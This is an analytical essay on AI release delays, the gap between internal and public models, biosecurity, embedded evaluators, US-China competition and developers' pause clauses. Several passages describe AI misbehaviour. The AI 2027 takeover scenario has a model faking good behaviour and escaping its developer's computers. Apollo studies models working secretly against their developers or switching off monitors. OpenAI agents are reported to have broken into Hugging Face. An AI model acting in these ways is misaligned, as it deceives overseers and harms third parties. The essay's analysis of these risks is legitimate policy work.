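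In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the programme a "fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. If he is right, attackers had comparable models from the first day, and keeping Mythos from the public mainly inconvenienced defenders. Mozilla's results are evidence against his claim, although Firefox 148 and Firefox 150 were different versions and the company may have searched harder the second time. Anthropic also cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. That finding is about carrying out attacks rather than finding flaws, so it and Schneier's claim could both be correct.

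Garrity also points out on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of recorded vulnerabilities rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but attackers did not exploit more of them than a year earlier. This could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that defenders were keeping up. The data cannot show what a public release would have done, since Anthropic kept Mythos from the public throughout that period.

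An early-access window also creates risks. While maintainers work through the backlog, someone has to store descriptions of thousands of unrepaired flaws. Nick Reese of New York University said in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) that governments and independent hackers would want to steal them. A thief would not need the model to exploit the flaws. Slow reporting is also risky. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them, which shows that other people were finding the same ones.

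Commey also argues that a company that controls access to a model can keep its prices up and its customers dependent, whether or not the restriction improves security. Anthropic gave away much of the early access and said it lacked safeguards strong enough for a public release. But a company in its position could have a commercial interest in calling a model too dangerous to release beyond its customers.

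Even if the critics' figures are right, defenders probably gained from early access. Partners that had the staff to make repairs fixed real flaws, and a public release in April would have given attackers the model before that work was done. The case for continuing to exclude the public is weaker. It depends on how many repairs each extra month allows and how soon attackers can get a comparable model. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Commey warns that this lag is not the same as the time an attacker needs to find a substitute, but the estimate suggests that delaying public release for several years would protect very little.

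### From software flaws to biological misuse

The same access decision increasingly covers biology as well as cybersecurity. The release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describe gains in cybersecurity and biology for the later models Mythos 5 and 5.1, which the company again restricted to vetted organisations. But the argument for giving defenders access first relies on features of software that biology mostly lacks.

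A defender who finds a software flaw can fix it and copy the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. Even so, in Landolt and colleagues' model, users need nine weeks to install a patch, whatever AI model the defender has. Vaccines can take much longer to deploy, because they have to pass trials, factories have to make them, and people have to agree to take them. AI may speed up a vaccine's design, but these later steps could still take most of the time.

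Suppose a defence against a new biological threat takes five years on average to build (an invented figure), so μ = 0.2. Even if attackers could never find a substitute, a one-year window would have only an 18 percent chance of being long enough. A 50 percent chance would require a window of about three and a half years. If attackers found a substitute in two years on average, the chance for a one-year window would fall to 14 percent.

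Defenders may also not know what to prepare for. Searching Firefox for flaws produces a list of specific repairs, but asking a model how to make pathogens more dangerous produces a list of threats. Most of these may never be used, and the list itself is dangerous. Many of the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and better disease monitoring, work against a wide range of pathogens, and people can start on them without access to the newest model.

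Some biological defences can be patched like software. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. With early access to a model, they could look for harmful designs that their screening software misses, then correct the software within weeks. A short period of early access makes sense for this work, although it protects only against attackers who order from companies that screen.

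Opportunistic misuse is also a bigger concern in biology, because a single successful attack could kill very many people. A government with its own weapons programme may gain little from a public model, but a small group without expert knowledge could gain a great deal. Under those conditions, controlled access does better in Commey's model than an early-access window that ends in published weights. The developer can still release the rest of the model, as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's most advanced hacking features to vetted users. Biologists with a legitimate need can get separate access. But much of the knowledge needed to design a medicine also helps someone design a weapon, so strict limits would delay cures as well as attacks.

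## What developers and foreign rivals do while the public waits

Anthropic's own staff began using Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the first outside defenders got it through Project Glasswing. Four months later the public still did not have access. The *internal-public gap* is the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use. Postponing a release widens this gap as long as the developer keeps working, and widens it faster if the withheld model helps with the work. If the model doubles the pace of research, a developer that waits six months gets ahead of the public by what would previously have been a year of progress.

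### How a hidden model could shape its successors

The AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks this gap could be more dangerous than an early release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, tentatively recommends that nobody delay a public release without also slowing development and internal use. Its main concern is that an AI might seize power, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group. The argument describes a cycle:

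1. A company finishes an AI that can do AI research by itself. Its staff use the AI, but the public cannot.
2. The AI builds a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. Otherwise it goes to work on the next AI, and the cycle starts again.

The disaster happens in the third step, but the AI that does the research in the second step shapes its successor's goals. If those goals are wrong, testing the successor just before its release will probably be too late, because a superhuman AI might fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape from the company's computers. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, although humanity survives until 2030.

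Keeping the public away from these models could make matters worse. Only the company and perhaps a few officials would have the most powerful tools, and everyone else would have less time to understand what AI can do and prepare for it. Outside safety researchers could not study the newest models or use them in their work. Giving access to selected partners would help somewhat, but AI Futures Notes estimates that this would miss most of the benefits of a full release.

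Most of the danger in this cycle, however, comes from internal use and would exist without any delay. A company that released an AI on the day its staff started using it could still use it to build the same successor. Release would help only if outsiders then did something such as discover the AI's hidden goals or demand limits on automated research. That is plausible, but the post's main illustration is fictional.

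The claim that delays lead to larger jumps in capability holds only if the developer skips models or later shortens the delay. If a developer finishes a model every three months and holds each one for six, the public still gets a new model every three months, each one step better than the last. But a developer could easily skip a model or shorten the delay, since after six months it may have a better model ready to release instead, and a rival's release may lead it to end the wait early.

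The AI Futures Project would have companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for their own research, reversing the usual order. Dario Amodei proposes waiting before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would also slow internal use but would not require a public release. One drawback of either rule is that using a model internally can help its developer find out whether it is safe.

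### Misuse and help for other developers

A public release also gives a model to people who want to do harm. AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably make people safer in the short term. Over one to five years, the effect is less clear, because gradual releases help society learn about the risks and let more people work on defences. In the longer term, the main danger may come from weapons that future AIs invent. Society's general ability to manage AI would then matter more than any particular defence, which favours earlier release.

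Developers could instead keep every model well behind the frontier until defenders had used a better one. The post acknowledges that this might be the best protection against misuse but says it would be expensive and require discipline. If a much stronger model became public anyway, society would be less prepared for it.

The long-term argument is less persuasive when a single early mistake could be catastrophic. Better preparation in five years will not help people who die in an epidemic next year. But a developer can often avoid choosing between releasing a model and postponing it by withholding only the most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. The public then learns roughly how capable the model is without being able to use all of it.

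According to the post, the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it helps other AI developers. They can use a public model to automate their research or train new models on its answers, which speeds up AI development and reduces the leader's advantage. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research. But a strict block could also hinder outside safety researchers, who use many of the same methods, which would remove one of the benefits of releasing the model.

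Delaying a release might still be worthwhile as a first step towards slowing development. A company or government that has learned to hold back a finished model may find it easier to restrict internal use later. But some safety rules apply mainly at release. If developers had to pay for harm their models caused, for example, they might delay public access while continuing to use the models for research, because internal research rarely causes direct harm that anyone can sue over.

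Internal use of a model kept from the public can still harm outsiders directly if the developer's agents can reach the internet. Investigators traced the July break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's own agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the revelation led to a wave of admissions about similar incidents, including an attack on an Australian government website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI and described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

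### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software patch cannot fix them. Users have to switch to algorithms that the findings do not affect, such as the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

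The companies did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. It is unclear whether they found the same weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reported that the companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, a few days after the US National Security Agency (NSA) had called them a "significant threat". Both descriptions could be accurate if attacks are still some way off and replacing the algorithms takes years, but a bank deciding what to replace first cannot check whether that is so.

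The companies' plans are better evidence of how serious the problem is than their reassurance. They had expected to finish moving their systems to the new standards several years from now, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They would be unlikely to make such an expensive change for a minor problem. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

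Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing the details was fairly safe.

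Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how outsiders could check such results. For HAWK, anyone could run the attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to verify because it only made an attack faster. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem means what its authors intended. Outsiders can do neither check if a company withholds its methods, so the most serious findings may be the hardest for the public to verify.

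These discoveries support holding back at least the code-breaking abilities of the new models. If the companies had released them before anyone replaced the vulnerable algorithms, attackers could have used them to look for the same weaknesses. But secrecy also left two companies and a government to decide what everyone else would learn. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, which they appeared to be continuing. The public could hardly have judged that dispute without knowing what the research had found.

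### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can give the public some of this information even if the developer doesn't release the model. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company computers and office space, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

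Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Regulators can force a bank to change course, while METR can only publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially. The METR team also does not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

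Other evaluators get less freedom. Those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Under these terms, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge.

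On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether models do so in tests or have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

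These evaluators can learn things that a public release would not reveal. Customers do not see a model's training or what it does on the developer's own network. Evaluators could also, in principle, confirm a dangerous discovery without publishing the method. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. The AI Futures Project fears that the public will lack this kind of information.

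How much the public learns depends on evaluators' contracts. Zvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees reveal unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an engineer described a model's attempt to switch off a monitor, Apollo might have to leave this out of its report. It could still disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

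Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had narrow assignments and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo mostly talks to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask to speak to others. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them over time.

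Trade secrets will continue to cause conflict. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications in early October, partly because they feared evaluators would take information to rivals. Details of how a company trains its models can be both valuable to competitors and essential for judging risk. The companies also choose their evaluators, who may hesitate to publish something that could lose them the next contract.

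Even evaluators with perfect access could learn only part of what public use reveals. A team of six can't observe how millions of people use a model and is unlikely to see its rarest failures. Their presence also doesn't give anyone outside the company the model's benefits or reduce the company's power. Evaluators are most useful for studying the dangers of internal use, which a public release would reveal least about.

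### How far Chinese developers are behind

Foreign developers can also catch up while a US company holds back a model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate is based on public release dates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argued in a December 2026 analysis that these dates understate the US lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The analysis adds about two months to the lead to adjust for this.

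Other estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Chinese developers may be training their models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on the public tests. In December, Sebastian Raschka used scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

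US companies have far more computing power than this gap suggests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that alone should put China about 13 months behind. The IFP thinks distillation makes up about half of this lag, or 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit to having four times as many chips.

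These figures fit a simple rule in which each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(R)

If the US has 16 times as much computing power as China, its lead is four doublings, or 13 months. If China had four times as many chips, the ratio would fall to 4 and the lead to two doublings, or 6.5 months. By the same rule, US developers that gave up half their chips would lose about three months of their lead. Slowing development would therefore use up only part of the lead.

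Chinese developers also benefit from US companies' work in other ways, which ChinaTalk compares to a cyclist riding in a leader's slipstream. They can copy techniques that US companies have already proved and buy the same training data months later at a much lower price. The 13-month estimate is therefore only a rough guide to how far behind they would be without US help. The estimate that distillation recovers 6.5 months is also uncertain, because the IFP based it on limited evidence, such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1.

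### Why a delay might preserve the lead

If Chinese developers rely on public US models, withholding those models slows Chinese developers too. Suppose US developers release each model as soon as it is ready, and Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind. US developers then start holding each model for six months. If Chinese developers copy only from public models, they also fall back about six months. They are then about 12.5 months behind the best US models and still about 6.5 months behind the best public ones.

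The result is different if rivals learn mostly in ways that don't require a public release. The table uses the simplifying assumption that their delay is proportional to the share of copying that does require one.

| Share that requires public release | Lead of the best US models | Lead of public US models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| None | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

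This also stops working if the delay is too long. If Chinese developers can stay within 13 months of the US frontier on their own, a one-year delay leaves public US models at most one month ahead. With any delay longer than 13 months, Chinese companies would offer better models to the public than US companies would. Chinese models are often open-weight, so the delay would then no longer keep the capability from the public.

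Recent events support the claim that copying matters. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation. It estimates that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. In November, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Z.AI had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards. Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

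New US limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month, so the causes are hard to separate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that blocking distillation mainly slows the post-training of interim models. Pre-training the next flagship depends more on access to chips. A release delay might therefore slow China's smaller updates more than its biggest advances.

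These safeguards also weaken the case for delay. If US companies can prevent most distillation of the models they release, they can keep much of their lead without making the public wait. The safeguards may cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But ChinaTalk describes ways around them, such as companies that resell access to Claude through foreign servers. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, others can still train on its answers and the steps it takes in a programming task.

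### What could cancel the effect

Withholding a model does little against spies or researchers who change jobs. CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage and smuggled or rented chips alongside distillation as ways China tries to overcome its shortage of computing power. A company that announces a powerful model but withholds it can also help its rivals by showing them what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

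A delay would hardly affect some Chinese companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the large technology companies depend on distillation much less than independent start-ups, because they have more data of their own. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make overtaking it hard. Cutting the other companies off from models to distill might push them towards original research too, which would slow them at first but could make them stronger competitors later.

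A rival may also catch up in the ability that matters most. In September, Z.AI reported that its open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes that this is only one measure and that Mythos was well ahead on others. But an average lead of seven months does little to reassure a defender worried about attacks that exploit software flaws.

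The reasoning also depends on all the leading US companies waiting. If Anthropic held back its models but OpenAI did not, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's, and Anthropic could end its delay early for fear of its domestic rival. Customers might also switch to Chinese models. In June, the US government's restrictions led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, which gave users a reason to try other models, and Z.AI announced GLM-5.2 the next day. ChinaTalk expects US companies to lose revenue from delays, but doubts that all of it would go to China.

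If countries gain most from using AI widely, a lead in unreleased models may not help much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy in which China accepts having models one or two years behind but puts AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the US does. US businesses that had to wait for new models would lose ground in that contest.

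A US lead is also not a benefit in itself if everyone's welfare counts, including that of people in China. It helps if it gives careful developers time to make AI safer, but it can also concentrate power. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) proposes giving the US military exclusive access to breakthrough models before the public gets them. This would preserve a military advantage by widening the gap that worries the AI Futures Project.

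Companies may not use the extra time for safety, either. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allows. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be to allow a slowdown, and none had a clear answer. If no lead ever seems large enough, developers will use the months they gain by delaying releases to build stronger models.

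## Pause clauses in developers' own safety policies

A developer that writes a pause clause decides how it will behave before it faces pressure to release. In the two-period example, a company that bears half the harm gains 2 units by releasing its model at once instead of waiting for the test, although waiting would be better for society. The company would wait if it had promised to and the loss of trust from breaking that promise outweighed the 2 units. The clause turns the right to postpone into a duty, which helps when the company would otherwise release too early but does harm when a false alarm triggers the clause.

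### What a clause has to specify

A complete pause clause specifies the capability that triggers it, the test that detects this capability, who decides, what stops, what ends the pause, and what the developer will do if a rival goes ahead. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 revision).

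| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI that can replace the company's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | A "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, hacking or AI research |
| Test | No fixed test; a risk report every three to six months | Evaluations during development and before release | Early-warning tests that should sound before a model reaches the level |
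| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What stops | Development and release | Release at High, further development at Critical | Release, and possibly development |
| What ends the pause | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of Anthropic's lead | Sufficient safeguards | A safety case that the governance body accepts |
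| If a rival goes ahead | The duty to delay may lapse | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Google DeepMind may not follow its own protocols |

Anthropic's promise to delay is narrower than the rest of its policy. The policy describes models that could help people with basic training make biological weapons, but the promise does not cover them. For these models, Anthropic promises only to keep its protections against this misuse at least as strong as they are now. The policy has no threshold for hacking.

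The remaining trigger is hard to apply. It is met if a model could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February and admits that it has been difficult to define. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic could accept this estimate and still deny that it had crossed the threshold, because its definition covers capabilities as a whole and uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much as the baseline.

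OpenAI sets a different threshold for the same danger. Its Critical level requires either an AI that does research better than any human, or AI that speeds up development so that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Anthropic's clause could therefore apply when the pace of development doubled, while OpenAI's still allowed work to continue.

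At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume once it has specified those measures, even if it has not implemented them, although another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards do not set a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

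All three policies make some allowance for rivals. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) permits the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully add to the overall danger. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, it needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest.

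### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels used for biosafety laboratories, and matched each level with required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the sentence that required the company to pause training of more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The policy let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

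Anthropic loosened the details in later versions of its policy. In October 2024, it replaced preset tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, and doubled the interval between full assessments to six months. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building a model at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had still not published the warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

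Each of these changes had a reason. Anthropic argued, for instance, that the main biological danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that an employee who stole the model was unlikely to cause this. But the changes also show how a company can keep a promise by revising what it requires. After all of them, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the central commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

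Version 3.0 ended this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would become unable to do safety research at the frontier. The company therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

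This argument for preemption is sound but limited. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before a careless rival had tested it. The argument also assumes that rivals' speed is fixed, although some rivals copy from Anthropic's models and would also slow down if Anthropic stopped releasing them.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI preferred an honest policy to commitments that the company would not keep, but warned that others might use the change as an excuse. This is a real drawback, because other developers copied the first policy and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on such frameworks. Zvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. In a second post,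 Zvi called the new version a plan of action that rests on trust, since nothing in it seemed likely to restrain the company significantly.

The criticism returned on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so their signatures are poor evidence of what they think about pause clauses. The charge about self-improvement is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's remaining duty to delay covers exactly the models that could automate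 AI research, and that duty can end when a competitor catches up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), answers such criticism with a different theory of how one company can influence others, a "race to the top" in which recruits and customers reward a careful company and its competitors copy it. He thinks this works best when the careful company leads the field, though he accepts that leading also speeds up the field. If he is right, a developer that gave up the lead by pausing alone would lose influence over other developers' safety practices. But a company also sets an example by visibly keeping its promises, and Anthropic has now shown competitors that a developer can drop one and stay in business.

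### Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

A company is most likely to break a promise to wait when it would lose the most by keeping it. Suppose the company in the two-period example would lose 5 units of trust by breaking its promise. Without a rival, it would gain only 2 units by releasing early, so it keeps the promise. If a rival would take half of the later benefits while the company waited, waiting is worth 4 units instead of 8, and releasing early gains the company 6. It then breaks the promise, although society would still be better off if it waited, provided the rival's behaviour stayed the same.

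A company may lose less trust by rewriting its policy than by openly violating it. If it would lose only 1 unit by announcing a new version of the policy first, the clause fails even without a rival. A company could make rewriting harder by requiring outside consent or a long notice period. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

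The forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history* describes a scenario in which Anthropic stops with a two-month lead and loses perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day. Over 60 days that would come to $120 billion, about 9 percent of the company's $1.3 trillion valuation in late November. But when Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November that training of the next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, the shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Investors may have welcomed the caution or something else in the essay, and a short delay before training begins is much easier to bear than withholding a finished product indefinitely.

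A promise that depends on rivals is easier to keep, but may never take effect. Anthropic commits itself to delay in two situations, both of which require a model above its automation threshold:

1. It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
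2. It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It then delays until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, where models of AI races predict the worst outcomes. The first should also be rare, since Amodei says that US developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The second becomes less likely as the number of competitors grows. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of proving itself careful, the chance that all of them would do so would be 34 percent with three competitors and 17 percent with five. Anthropic may still pause outside these situations, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April, but it would have that option without the clause.

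Conditional promises could still help if several companies made them. A developer that knew its rivals would match its safeguards would have a reason to improve them. But if each company promises to be careful only once the others are, they can all keep their promises without any of them being careful, so they need some way to adopt safeguards together.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

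1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The third step removes much of the penalty for stopping, because a developer that stops after finding a danger no longer falls behind its rivals. In the example, if the rivals also wait, the company still gets its later benefits, and a loss of 5 units of trust is again enough to make it keep its promise.

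Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the weakest, each developer pauses voluntarily, and only public pressure enforces the pause. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

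With a shared auditor, unlike with an agreement alone, developers do not have to show each other their models, and a company cannot quietly decide that its own model has passed. But a single mistake by the auditor stops every developer. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and the tests wrongly fail a safe model 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 64 percent. If the auditor ran a second, independent test before telling the others to stop, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. The scheme also tempts developers that have fallen behind, since a pause that stops the leader gives them time to catch up if they can continue other work. It does not bind developers that never join, which today would include some with open-weight models.

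### The antitrust obstacle

Alaga and Schuett single out competition law as an obstacle. Companies that agree to keep products off the market are doing what a cartel does. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices might lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

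The four versions carry different legal risks. The Sherman Act does not stop a company from deciding on its own to wait, even if it expects others to follow, so the voluntary version is the safest legally, though it is also the weakest in practice. An explicit agreement carries the most legal risk. Having every developer hire the same auditor might not reduce that risk, because a court could treat identical contracts as a single agreement if each developer signed knowing that the others would. A legal duty to pause removes the risk because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

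Developers have some options short of that. They can jointly ask for legislation, and can ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A common testing standard that lets each company choose its own release date is easier to defend than an agreement on dates. European law can also exempt an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, if it restricts competition no more than necessary. But a company that has just found a dangerous capability cannot wait a year for a legal opinion, so developers would have to settle these questions beforehand.

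Anthropic's language suggests that the obstacle matters to it. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes Anthropic's planned policy on the pace of development, which would still be a single company's document.

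### Whether a clause has ever delayed a release

The clearest case involved only a short delay. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly finished, might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger safeguards for models at ASL-3, and if these were not ready, the company had to weaken the model or postpone it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says that Amodei ordered more tests despite pressure from competitors and a funding round he was about to close. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The clause gave staff a threshold to test against and made the release depend on the result, though it never required a pause, and Amodei might have ordered the tests without it.

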